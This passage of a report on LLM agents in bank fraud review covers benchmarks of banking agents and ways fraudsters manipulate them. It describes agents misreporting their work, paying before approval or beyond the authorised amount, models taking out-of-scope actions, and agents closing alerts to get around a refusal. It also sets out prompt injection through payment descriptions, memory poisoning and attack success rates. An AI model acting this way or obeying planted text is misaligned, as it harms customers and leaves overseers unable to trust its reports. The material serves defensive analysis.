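A fraud score is calibrated if the bank can read it as a probability, and Sharma's was far from calibrated. The basic version of the model gave 103,165 test transactions a score between 0.2 and 0.8, but only 184 of them, about one in 560, were fraudulent. Much of the gap probably arose because Sharma gave the rare frauds extra weight in training, a common technique that raises scores.

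Half of the 60 cases were fraudulent by design, but fraud is much rarer among the full 103,165 transactions. If the agent behaved the same way on all of them, it would end roughly 6,900 wrongful holds and release about 37 more frauds. At £40 for a hold and £2,000 for a fraud, the agent would now cost less than the simple rule. Releasing every transaction would cost even less, because only one in 560 is fraudulent, far below the 2% at which it pays to hold a £2,000 payment. The agent's advantage over the rule would therefore exist only because the bank had set its cut-off badly.

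A bank can correct a badly calibrated fraud score by checking how often payments in each score band turned out to be fraudulent. An agent's verdict is harder to correct because it doesn't include a probability. "Not fraud" might mean a 1% chance of fraud or a 40% chance, and the bank should release a £2,000 payment at 1% but hold it at 40%.

### What if the agent can find new evidence?

Every tool in Sharma's experiment used the same model and features as the score, so the agent had no independent evidence. There was also little more to find in PaySim, because most senders appear only once and have no history to compare with. The agent in the example of the $4,800 transfer was in a much better position because it found a chat message about a "safe account", which the score did not include.

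The system in *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) had more to search, and it did improve on the fraud score. (An earlier version of the paper called the system the FAA Framework, and other authors still use that name.) The system consists of several agents running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. One agent plans each step. Another writes and runs code to search the transaction database and draw charts, which a vision agent interprets. When the planner finds nothing left that is likely to change the assessment, another agent writes a report, and a "detective" agent reads it and gives the verdict.

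For example, a purchase takes place 500 miles from the cardholder's home. The planner requests the locations of her purchases from the past week. The coding agent maps them, the vision agent finds one cluster near her home and another near the suspicious purchase, and the planner requests a closer look at both places. Investigations took about seven steps on average.

Shuster and colleagues tested the system on two synthetic card datasets, Sparkov and CCTD. In samples of 500 transactions, half of them fraudulent, it caught 98% of the frauds in Sparkov and 99% in CCTD. Nearly all the transactions it labelled as fraud were fraudulent, but this depends on the high share of fraud in the samples. The reported figures imply that it wrongly labelled about 2.4% of the legitimate Sparkov transactions as fraud. Only about 0.5% of transactions in the full Sparkov dataset are fraudulent, and at that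 rate more than four out of five transactions the system labelled as fraud would be legitimate.

Their more useful experiment resembles what a bank would do. They trained a conventional detection model, chose its best cut-off, and had the agents investigate the 1,500 transactions scored closest to it, out of about half a million. The agents' verdicts replaced the model's for those transactions. The share of all frauds caught rose from 68% to 74% on Sparkov and from 69% to 79% on CCTD, while false alarms fell. F1, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of accusations that are correct, rose by 8.7 to 8.8%.

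This is the best evidence that an investigating agent can improve on a score. It fits the explanation that Sharma's agent failed because it lacked new information, but the two experiments also used different language models and data. A test that changed only the tools would show whether new information made the difference.

Synthetic data is another reason for doubt, because a simulator can leave clues that real fraudsters do not. In PaySim, Sharma found that the change in the sender's balance matched the transaction amount almost exactly in 99% of frauds, but in only 21% of legitimate transactions. The detection model was nearly perfect with the balance fields included, so Sharma removed them. Shuster and colleagues also had to delete the word "fraud" from Sparkov's merchant names. An agent that writes its own code to search a database could well find other such clues, so somebody needs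 to repeat the experiment on real payments.

Work on related tasks also suggests that language models perform much better with relevant evidence. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested them on money-laundering alerts. A model given only limited details of the alert reached an F1 of 0.41 and did worse than conventional statistical models. With retrieved evidence it reached 0.59, and the paper's full method reached 0.62. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, found that models close to guessing on fraud datasets improved substantially when given similar past transactions as examples. Sharma's agent also had similar past transactions, but its tool returned them as distances, which the agent weighted too heavily.

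Searching adds a risk that the agent will find nothing and conclude that nothing is wrong. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) studied agents that investigate alerts about possible computer intrusions. It tested five existing designs on 225 investigations of real attacks each, and between 97 and 208 of each design's investigations included at least one search that returned nothing. Agents that reached a verdict without retrieving any records often dismissed the attack. With a redesigned procedure, only ten of the 225 investigations included an empty search, and the agents missed far fewer attacks. A fraud agent could make the same mistake if it searched the wrong department's records for the customer's chat.

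### Do stronger models remove the problem?

Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024 and GPT-5 mini from 2025, so a bank might expect the best models of late 2026 to do better. The closest test comes from Visa's *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which gave records of 10,000 card transactions to models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, and asked for a score from 1 to 1,000. One in ten transactions belonged to a rare class that Visa wants to detect but doesn't identify, so it's unclear whether the results concern fraud.

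At the false-positive rate Visa uses in its operations, none of these general models caught any transactions in the rare class, while Visa's production model caught 37.5% on a larger test set. This comparison may exaggerate the gap. Visa doesn't disclose the rate, but if it is very low, a sample with 9,000 ordinary transactions allows hardly any false alarms, so a few ordinary transactions with very high scores could reduce a model's result to zero. On a measure that covers all possible cut-offs, newer generations did consistently better than older ones, and GPT-6 Astra did best.

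Calibration also improved, but only partly. The three best models gave average scores of 0.06 to 0.11 (converted to a 0–1 scale), close to the 10% share of the rare class in the sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, scored half of the transactions above 0.96. However, GPT-6 Astra gave ordinary transactions an average score of 0.09. Almost all of Visa's real transactions are ordinary, so the same scores would overstate the risk many times over.

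Training on payment outcomes helped much more than general ability. Dou and colleagues trained a language model with one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on billions of Visa's labelled records. It caught 38.3% of the rare class, slightly more than the production model. Averaging the two models' scores raised the figure to 45.9%, because each model caught cases the other missed, amounting to about 8% of the class. The two models made different mistakes, whereas Sharma's agent shared 15 of its 21 errors with the fraud score.

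One plausible reason, given by Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, is that a general model has not learned which signals matter in a particular business or how much weight to give them. They trained small models on real orders from a Chinese payment company, rewarding correct verdicts, and report substantial gains.

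Large language models also have trouble with tables of numbers. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 small tables of examples and asked it to classify new rows without tools. It could find and copy one column among 60, but its predictions got worse as the tables got wider, while those of eight conventional methods held steady or improved. This matters for an agent that weighs numbers by reading them, as Sharma's did, though an agent that writes code can leave the arithmetic to ordinary software.

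Dou and colleagues tested whether a general model can replace the fraud score, and for now it apparently cannot. They did not test the models as investigators, with an alert, search tools and a score to improve on. Stronger models may well investigate better, since they are better at writing code and following a long series of steps, but none of these experiments tests a leading model of late 2026 in that role.

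### A convincing reason and a correct decision

Sharma's agent wrote a coherent reason each time it replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. For the 411,566.70 withdrawal, it correctly stated that the score was high, that there were nine senders, and that the nearest legitimate transaction was closer. But it gave the distance too much weight, and a reader who did not know how little the distance meant would probably have found the reason persuasive.

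Garnelo and Czarnecki tested whether a model's stated reason fits its answers. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to classify points in 20 simple two-column tasks and state the rule it had used, then drew the boundary that rule implied. Both the predictions and the rule fitted the data in six tasks, and neither did in ten. In the other four, the predictions were largely right but the rule was wrong, so an analyst who checked only the stated rule would have been misled.

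Training may not fix this problem. Lin and colleagues rewarded their models for correct verdicts, which does not directly train a model to describe its reasoning accurately.

The quality of explanations is hard to measure, so researchers often use a substitute. Shuster and colleagues had no fraud expert, so they used two other language models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate the evidence their agents had collected. The models rated all of it as relevant and consistent with the rest of the report, and about 71% of it as having a high impact on the level of suspicion. These ratings suggest that the reports are orderly, but Sharma's agent also cited relevant evidence in the withdrawal case and still reached the wrong verdict. A more informative test would give fraud analysts a mix of right and wrong verdicts with their reasons, and measure how often the analysts spot the wrong ones.

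### Does the agent at least save time?

The evidence here is somewhat better, although most of it comes from other fields. A survey of research on computer-security teams, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), describes a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot with 149 novice analysts. Those with the assistant worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, the participants knew whether they had the assistant, and the study had not been peer-reviewed. The novices made the decisions themselves, so the trial didn't test how well the assistant would decide alone.

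The closest thing to a field trial in financial crime is a one-month live run of a system for finding mule accounts, described in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026). A detection model chose the accounts, a language model wrote a narrative for each alert, and three full-time analysts reviewed them. The analysts reported that the narratives reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts and let them judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. Monthly alerts rose from 211 under the old rules to 302, which the paper attributes to broader coverage. The increase came from the detection model, not the narratives. The trial did not make the comparison a bank would most want, between an agent's decisions and the analysts' decisions on the same cases.

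### What the published tests leave out

Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, surveyed the research up to May 2026 and found 18 sources on fraud and investigation. None of them reported the time per decision, the cost per decision in money, or calibration. Gabani proposes that anyone who wants to put a language model into live use should be able to answer five questions:

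- How quickly must the system answer, and what share of cases will go to the language model?
- What does each decision cost at the expected volume, and is the benefit worth it?
- Which outputs trigger an action, which go to a person, and which lead to nothing?
- Does the retrieved evidence support the written reasons, and can tests detect invented ones?
- What happens when somebody plants misleading text or instructions in the material that the model reads?

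The question about triggers should also cover calibration, because a threshold is unreliable if the probabilities behind it are inaccurate. Gabani adds that researchers should separately measure the effect on reviewers, including their accuracy, their workload and whether they rely on the system too much.

Gabani applied the checklist to the FAA Framework as one of the most detailed examples available. The FAA Framework had reported the number of steps, the quality of the evidence and the volume of text processed over 500 investigations, but not time, monetary cost, calibration, explicit thresholds for action or any test against an adversary. In the current version, an investigation with charts takes in more than 200,000 tokens, or word fragments, so the 1,500 borderline cases would require over 300 million. Whether that is worth the cost depends on the price of the model and on how many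 wrongful holds the agent ends.

The survey also has limits. Gabani did all the coding alone, and searched specifically for fairness audits and live systems in content moderation but did no equally targeted search for speed and cost figures in fraud work. There is little coverage of bank fraud because most of the published work comes from universities or concerns telecoms. Three systems dominate the research on agents that investigate. Banks may have better evidence that they keep private. The Visa experiment appeared after the survey and examines the models' scores in some detail, but it does not disclose the false-positive rate or what the detected class means, so another company cannot easily apply the result.

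A bank can run the basic comparison itself. Sharma recommends testing an agent against the simplest available alternative, such as a cut-off on the existing score, before assuming that the agent adds anything. The bank can use old alerts for this test, although for many of the payments it refused, it never learned whether they were fraudulent.

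## What goes wrong when the agent can act?

An agent can judge a payment correctly and still harm the customer if it then fails to make the right changes in the bank's records. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested both steps with 50 tasks in two simulated banks, which had customer records, policies and working payment tools. On the 25 tasks with fixed instructions, four leading models made the correct main decision in 574 of 800 attempts. In 173 of those 574 (30%), they then failed to complete the required actions.

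These tasks come mostly from lending, payments and trust management, so the fraud-desk examples below are illustrations unless a source is given. All of the failures can happen without an attacker, although a criminal could deliberately cause some of them.

### Mistakes in a single case

An agent can act on the wrong customer or payment when a search returns several plausible matches. Suppose Maria Lopez reports a stolen card and the bank has two customers with that name. The agent picks the first record, which belongs to the other customer, and blocks her card while the thief keeps spending on the stolen one. Every tool call succeeds because blocking that card is a valid request. The bank will probably first learn of the mistake from the other customer, whose card has stopped working even though her account has no alert.

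*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated business tasks such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims. On average, in about 10% of failed attempts, the agent made a change that went through but was wrong, such as updating the wrong record. For Claude Opus 5, the most successful model in the test, the share was 2%.

The agent can also choose the right customer but apply too strong a restriction. A card system may offer temporary holds and permanent blocks through similar tools, or through one tool with an optional end date. If the agent leaves the date blank, the system may treat the block as indefinite, even if the agent writes "temporary hold" in the case notes. The early sign is a restriction with no end date in the records, but the customer may not notice until her rent payment fails.

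In one of Rupawalla's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar error with payments. It had authority to pay two suppliers instalments of $6,720 and $4,760, but in five of eight attempts it paid their entire remaining balances, $21,320 too much.

The agent can also act on stale data, because an investigation takes minutes and the customer's records can change in the meantime. Suppose the agent reads at 10:00 that a customer has not answered the app's question about a card purchase. She confirms the purchase at 10:02, and the card system lifts the hold. At 10:04 the agent finishes its investigation and blocks the card because she has not responded. A language model works from the text of its earlier tool results, which does not update when the records change. The bank can find the mistake from the timestamps, since the block is later than the confirmation, but the customer will discover it sooner,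 when the shop declines her card again.

An agent can also create stale data for the next person. In an equipment-financing task, the four models in Rupawalla's study replaced a review note in 31 of 32 attempts, losing the statement that the supporting documents were already attached. On a fraud desk, the lost line could record the customer's confirmation.

Other cases go wrong because the agent stops halfway. After a card theft, the bank has to block the card, order a replacement, start a refund and tell the customer. If the replacement order fails because the customer's address is out of date, the agent may leave her without a card. Failing to recover from this kind of error accounted for about 80% of failures on average in Li and colleagues' tests. In one test, an employee asked for wider access to an internal system. The tool refused the request because he already had some access, but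 the agent replied "I've updated your access accordingly" and ended the conversation. A fraud agent could similarly promise a new card that nobody has ordered. The bank's records would immediately show a blocked card with no replacement order, but the customer might wait a week before asking where the new card was.

Repeating an action can be as harmful as leaving one out. When a request to the payment system times out, the agent gets no reply, but the system may already have carried out the request. If the agent tries again, it may, for example, refund $640 twice. The error usually shows up as two identical entries a minute or two apart.

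*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes an agent that repeated a transaction even though no time-out had occurred. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly processed a $15.50 purchase and credited the customer with 155 loyalty points. When the simulated customer pressed for details that the tools had not returned, the agent wrongly claimed that it had made up the earlier result. It then ran the whole purchase again, leaving her with 310 points. In another test, Grok 4.6 submitted the same rejected PIN 18 times until the test's time limit ended the run. The task did not require a PIN, and the agent had already found the order status that the customer wanted.

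Payment software commonly gives each request a unique reference so that the receiving system can ignore a second copy. This works only if the agent reuses the reference when it repeats a request, and it doesn't catch two different actions that have the same effect. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent had to credit a merchant for returned goods and charge processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the models deducted the fees from the credits and then also charged them separately. Most of these attempts left the merchant $344.20 short, although neither the credits nor the charges would have looked like duplicates.

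### Six steps at 99%

Suppose a stolen-card case has six steps: find the right card, block it, cancel pending purchases, order a replacement, open a refund claim and message the customer. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it would complete all six correctly in 0.99⁶, or about 94%, of cases. If a bank had 1,000 such cases a day, the agent would make at least one mistake in about 59 of them. To complete 99% of cases correctly, it would need to be about 99.8% accurate at each step.

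The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how reliable current agents are per action. Li and colleagues' tests included tasks in which staff at an online bank ask for access to internal systems. These tasks took 6.7 actions on average, and Claude Opus 5 completed 70.6% of attempts. If every action had been equally difficult, that would imply a success rate of about 95% per action.

Real steps are not independent, which can help or hurt. A clear error message gives the agent a chance to recover. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked a transfer of $1,000, found that the account held too little and told the customer. She corrected the amount to $50, and the agent checked and sent that. But a wrong choice at the first step may produce no error message. If the agent selects the wrong Maria Lopez, it can complete the other five steps correctly on the wrong customer's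 account.

### Mistakes across many cases

When an agent misreads a policy, it may make the same mistake for every customer the policy covers. Suppose a bank's policy says to restrict accounts "linked to" a confirmed mule account. The person who wrote it meant other accounts under the same criminal's control, but the agent includes everyone who has sent money to the mule account. With 30 mule accounts and 100 senders each, it would restrict 3,000 people's accounts, many of them belonging to victims. In a team of human analysts, somebody would probably ask what "linked" meant. With the agent, the first sign would be a sudden rise in restrictions with the same stated reason, much as when Bank of America's automated filter froze benefit accounts.

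Rupawalla's results suggest that such mistakes can be very consistent. In one task, the models had to divide $40,000 among three partners. Gemini 4 Argon made the same wrong payments in all eight attempts, and Grok 4.7 made identical ones in seven of eight, apparently because both left out a $275 sum owed to the partnership. One partner received $165 too much at the expense of the other two, but the total was still correct. The two models come from different companies, so a bank cannot assume that a second model will catch the first one's misreading.

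A false rule may also spread from one agent to another. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, give the hypothetical example of an identity-checking agent that learns a false rule and passes its conclusions to anti-money-laundering agents. This weakness is plausible because the receiving agents may have no reason to check those conclusions.

Two agents can also undo each other's work. Suppose a fraud agent holds every transfer that scores above 90, while a customer-service agent releases payments that the customer has confirmed. A customer confirms a held transfer that scored 91, and the service agent releases it. The scoring system then gives it 91 again, and the fraud agent holds it again. Both agents are following their instructions, so a review of either one alone would find nothing wrong. The payment's history would show alternating holds and releases, and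 the customer would get contradictory messages. Goss and colleagues describe a similar loop between agents that reconcile and settle trades.

Targets create a less obvious problem. If a bank judges its agent by alerts closed per hour, careless releases will improve its score. In the earlier example of one million payments, six out of seven alerts were for legitimate payments, so an agent that released every one would be right 86% of the time and extremely fast. A manager might encourage this unintentionally by trying three versions of the agent's instructions and keeping the one that closes the most alerts, without realising that this version rarely opens the chat history. Goss and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent speeds up customer service by denying too many claims. One early sign is that the agent makes fewer tool calls per alert as it closes more alerts, while the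 fraud losses appear later, when victims report them.

A model may even act to satisfy a test requirement that it has imagined. In a trial run of one of Rupawalla's tasks, Gemini considered paying a customer a single credit of $204. It instead paid $121 and $83 because, it wrote in its reasoning, "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". The customer received the same total, so the split did no harm.

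The agent's decisions can also distort the fraud score. A bank retrains its scoring model on past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. If it never learned whether a refused payment was fraudulent, it may use the agent's verdict as the label. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses first payments to solicitors and the bank records them as fraud. The next version of the model will give such payments higher scores, and the agent will treat those scores as further evidence and refuse more of them. The reverse can happen when the agent releases a scam payment and the victim never reports it, because the payment enters the training data as legitimate.

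As this continues, the agent and the score will agree more often, which looks like progress. The warning sign is that customers report as much fraud as before or complain more about refused payments. Any rule that escalates cases where the agent and the score disagree will also find fewer of the mistakes.

The agent's behaviour can change even if nobody at the bank has changed anything. Goss and colleagues warn that banks using other companies' agents often have little insight into model updates. Suppose the agent releases the payments in 60% of alerts on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, although the payments look the same on both days. The supplier may have replaced the underlying model overnight, in which case the bank's earlier test results describe a system it no longer uses.

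A newer model can be worse at a particular job. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65% of attempts and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 58%. On car-insurance tasks, the success rate fell from 63% to 47%. A company that automatically switched to the newer model would have had a worse agent for this work, even though GPT-6 Astra is stronger on many other tests.

### Can agents repeat their successes?

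An agent's runs vary, so one success is weak evidence that it is reliable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, with minimum acceptable results set in advance. It also recommends separate reporting of measures such as task success, rule compliance and recovery from errors, because a combined score could hide a serious weakness.

The best-known banking benchmark, τ-Banking, simulates customer support at a financial technology company. The agent has to talk to a customer, find the relevant rules among about 700 documents and update the account. When Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) introduced the test in *τ-Knowledge* in March, the best models succeeded only about 25.5% of the time, and much less often when they had to succeed on repeated attempts at the same task. The top score has since doubled to 51.3%, achieved by Qwen3.8 Max, according to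 Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Finding the right rule is only part of the difficulty. Even when models in the original study were given the necessary documents, the best reached only about 40%, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026).

The table shows the model with the highest average success in each test, and how often that same model succeeded every time.

| Test | Best model on average | Average success | Tasks completed on every attempt |
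| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rupawalla, 25 banking tasks with fixed instructions | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 32% (8 attempts) |
| Rupawalla, 25 banking tasks with a simulated colleague | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 8% (8 attempts) |
| Li and colleagues, 507 business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 555 customer-service and sales tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% (3 attempts) |
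| Artificial Analysis, τ-Banking | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not reported |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and succeeding 20 times in a row is harder than succeeding three times in a row. But a bank should care more about the last column than the average, since it will use the agent on similar cases every day.

Claude Opus 5's result is more encouraging than it looks. It succeeded 20 times in a row on nearly half of the tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would do that only about 0.03% of the time, so it must be very reliable on some tasks and poor on others. A bank could find the reliable ones by testing. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B was much less predictable, succeeding at least once on 89% of the tasks but every time on only 11%. A supplier could therefore demonstrate a successful run of almost any task with a model that usually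 cannot repeat it.

Even 20 successes in a row are too few for a bank to rely on. An agent that fails one time in eight would have about a 7% chance of passing such a test. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the bank would need about 300 successes in a row.

Banerjee and colleagues found that judging four of the leading systems by their replies alone would have overstated their success by about 11 percentage points, because some replies described work that the agent had not done correctly. In tasks with explicit prohibitions, such as not changing another customer's record, agents obeyed the prohibitions in 91% of attempts but completed the whole task in only 67%. Checking only for forbidden actions could therefore miss failures such as leaving a customer without her card.

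Models did much better on narrow tasks. Several completed about 96% of Banerjee and colleagues' 73 payment tasks, many of which follow a fixed sequence such as checking a transfer and then sending it. The average on customer-support tasks was 56%. Placing a hold when clear conditions apply is probably more like the payment tasks, while investigating a confused victim's story may be closer to customer support, though none of these benchmarks tests either job directly.

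Rupawalla's test is the closest to bank work and gives the most worrying results. On nine tasks, the agent had to get approval before moving money. Of the 255 attempts in which agents moved money, they acted before they had approval in 31, exceeded the approved amount in five, and paid $20.47 too little in another five. Grok 4.7 made none of these mistakes in 67 attempts, so they are avoidable. The simulated banks let the unapproved payments through, but a policy gate that checked both the approval and the amount would have refused them.

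Rupawalla concludes that "agents should not yet be used unsupervised for financial workflows". That seems right for tasks this varied, but it may be too broad for an agent with a single well-tested action. The sample is small, and the tasks are private, so other researchers cannot easily check them. One of the tested models, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded part of the results, but Claude Opus 5.5's pass-or-fail decisions matched its decisions about 98% of the time.

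### Leading models that exceed their authority

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and did not always report accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. This happened in simulated cyberattack tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

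A bank's fraud agent should have far fewer tools than the agents in those tests. If it can only read case records and request a hold, it cannot attack another company's software, whatever conclusions it reaches. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent with so few tools would exceed its authority.

The more realistic risk is that the agent uses the tools it does have to get around a refusal. For example, if closing an alert lifts the hold on a payment, an agent that needs approval to release the payment could close the alert instead, using only tool calls the bank permits.

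Making an agent less likely to leave work unfinished may also make it more likely to go too far. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the shelved model had become better at completing tasks instead of stopping early. A bank might welcome that improvement in an agent that fails to order replacement cards, but the same persistence could lead the agent to work around a refusal.

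Inaccurate reporting matters even for an agent with the narrowest role, because analysts rely on its case notes. If the agent writes that it placed a 24-hour hold, analysts can confirm this only by checking the payment system's record.

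## Can a fraudster manipulate the agent?

The people under investigation write much of what a fraud agent reads. A criminal who has taken over an account can chat with the bank in the customer's name, and the owner of a mule account can upload an invoice to explain the money coming in. In the earlier example of one million payments, 800 of the 5,795 alerts concerned real fraud, so in about one case in seven a criminal had a reason to mislead the reviewer.

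Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, showed that an attacker could manipulate a bank's AI assistant by sending a customer a small payment. In a test at a European bank, whose assistant answers customers' questions in its app, Blue41 sent a customer account €0.02 with a carefully written payment description. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a fake request to log in again. Blue41 has an interest in publicising such weaknesses, and it did not name the bank, which has since fixed this one. The assistant was not a fraud agent, but a fraud agent reads the same payment descriptions and may be able to release money.

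| What the agent reads | Who may have written it |
| --- | --- |
| Payment reference | Anyone who sends money to or from the account |
| Merchant name | Whoever registered the shop, which may be fake |
| Dispute letter | The customer, somebody posing as her, or a customer making a false claim |
| Uploaded document | The customer or a forger |
| Chat or call transcript | The customer, a thief using her login, or a victim repeating what a scammer told her to say |
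| Similar past cases | Anyone whose payments or messages are in those cases |

### Instructions, planted cases, lies and test payments

In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in material the agent reads so that the agent will treat it as an instruction, such as one to close an alert. This can work because a language model receives the bank's instructions and this material through the same channel, with no clean separation between them, as the computing company Lambda explains in *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*. Criminals have already tried it on agents that can make payments. According to PowerDMARC, in April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published ten injected texts it had found in real use, including one meant to trigger a $5,000 PayPal payment.

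Injected text can also change a figure without changing which action the agent takes. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a planted "correction" changes the total. The agent uses the right tool and pays the right person, but sends the wrong amount.

A criminal can also poison the past cases that an agent uses for comparison by making a series of small payments that nobody disputes. A later fraudulent payment may then resemble earlier legitimate ones. Sharma's agent gave too much weight to the closest legitimate match, so it would have been easy to manipulate this way. One planted case can affect every later investigation that retrieves it.

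In a related experiment, researchers planted false entries in the memory of agents that trade cryptocurrency. According to a post on Princeton's AI blog, basic defences stopped most simple prompt injections, but even the strongest models followed the false memories more than half the time. The study is from 2025, so newer models may do better.

A forged builder's invoice can deceive an agent, as it can an analyst, because it looks real. The invoice contains no instructions, so better resistance to prompt injection does not help. The agent is right to treat the invoice as information, and its only mistake is to believe it. Language models may also have weaknesses that people do not share. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) cites work by Chang and colleagues, who found that small, targeted edits to scam messages could make models misclassify many more of them.

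Finally, a fraudster can test the agent by seeing which payments arrive, as in the earlier example of the builder's invoices. Criminals already use this method on logins, trying many usernames and passwords until some work. According to PYMNTS's *A Matter of Trust*, Capital One's chief scientist, Prem Natarajan, said that AI lets criminals keep adjusting their scams based on what succeeds.

A criminal can quickly find a fixed cut-off by sending test payments. Each test gives one yes-or-no answer, so ten tests can in principle distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cut-offs. An agent whose decisions vary from run to run is harder to predict, but the criminal may still succeed by trying repeatedly. If the agent releases a certain fraudulent payment in 10% of runs and the bank reviews each attempt from scratch, ten attempts give the criminal a 65% chance of getting at least one payment through.

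### Getting an innocent person's account restricted

Some attackers want the bank to stop a payment or block an account. An abusive former partner may want to cut a woman off from her money, or an extortionist may threaten to have a shop's account frozen. People already use the payment system for harassment, as Commonwealth Bank found with one-cent payments. An account holder usually cannot stop others from sending her money, so an attacker can add suspicious payments and incriminating references to her records. He can also report her for fraud.

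This attack exploits the bank's caution. When an agent is unsure about a transfer, it can usually keep holding it for another hour with little harm. But if it restricts accounts whenever it is unsure, it does what this attacker wants.

Security tests may overlook attempts to make an agent restrict somebody else's account. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes how to generate simulated banking attacks for training a detector. It suggests unauthorised transfers, data theft, password changes and tampering with scheduled payments as goals for these attacks, but not account restrictions. A detector trained on such examples might miss a payment reference that merely makes the payment's recipient look guilty.

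A better protection is to base restrictions on what the account holder did. A mule typically passes stolen money on quickly, while an innocent recipient may leave it untouched or ask the bank about it. If the money has just arrived, the bank can hold that deposit without restricting the rest of the account, much as the CFPB required of Wells Fargo.

### How often does prompt injection succeed?

The best public figures come from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. ("Indirect" means that the attacker plants the text in a document or record instead of typing it to the agent himself.)

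In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and must get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An attempt normally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

All 13 models were vulnerable. The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used software tools, as a fraud agent does, had the highest average rate at 4.8%, compared with 2.5% for programming agents.

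These rates understate the risk to a bank, because a fraudulent payment that the agent releases is lost even if the agent openly reports the release. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, whether or not it concealed the action, and the most resistant models did so in 1% to 3%.

Criminals can also try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 50 attempts, that chance is about 22% at the competition's lowest success rate and about 99% at its highest.

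Real attempts are not independent, partly because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. Nobody manipulated Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Fifty more attempts might achieve nothing against a bank's agent in situations like those 24, but the 22% could be far too low if its situations were more like the other 13.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
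| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general test | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and those for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. In each test, repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal, though less than the formula predicts.

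The formula also doesn't account for what attackers learn. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A criminal may need hundreds of attempts to find a text that works on a resistant model, but that text may then have an even chance of working again.

A fraudster can reuse a successful attack on other models and in other scenarios. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. One template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In a competition that Lambda ran with the University of California, Berkeley, many of the 1,433 winning attacks also shared a form that worked across different fields. A bank therefore cannot assume that attackers will need to develop a new method just because its agent does unusual work.

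### How a bank differs from the competition

Competitors had several advantages over a real fraudster. They could read the whole conversation before attacking, they knew which action the agent had to take, and they saw its response at once. The organisers also asked suppliers to turn off their protective filters, and most of the models ran without their extended reasoning mode. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

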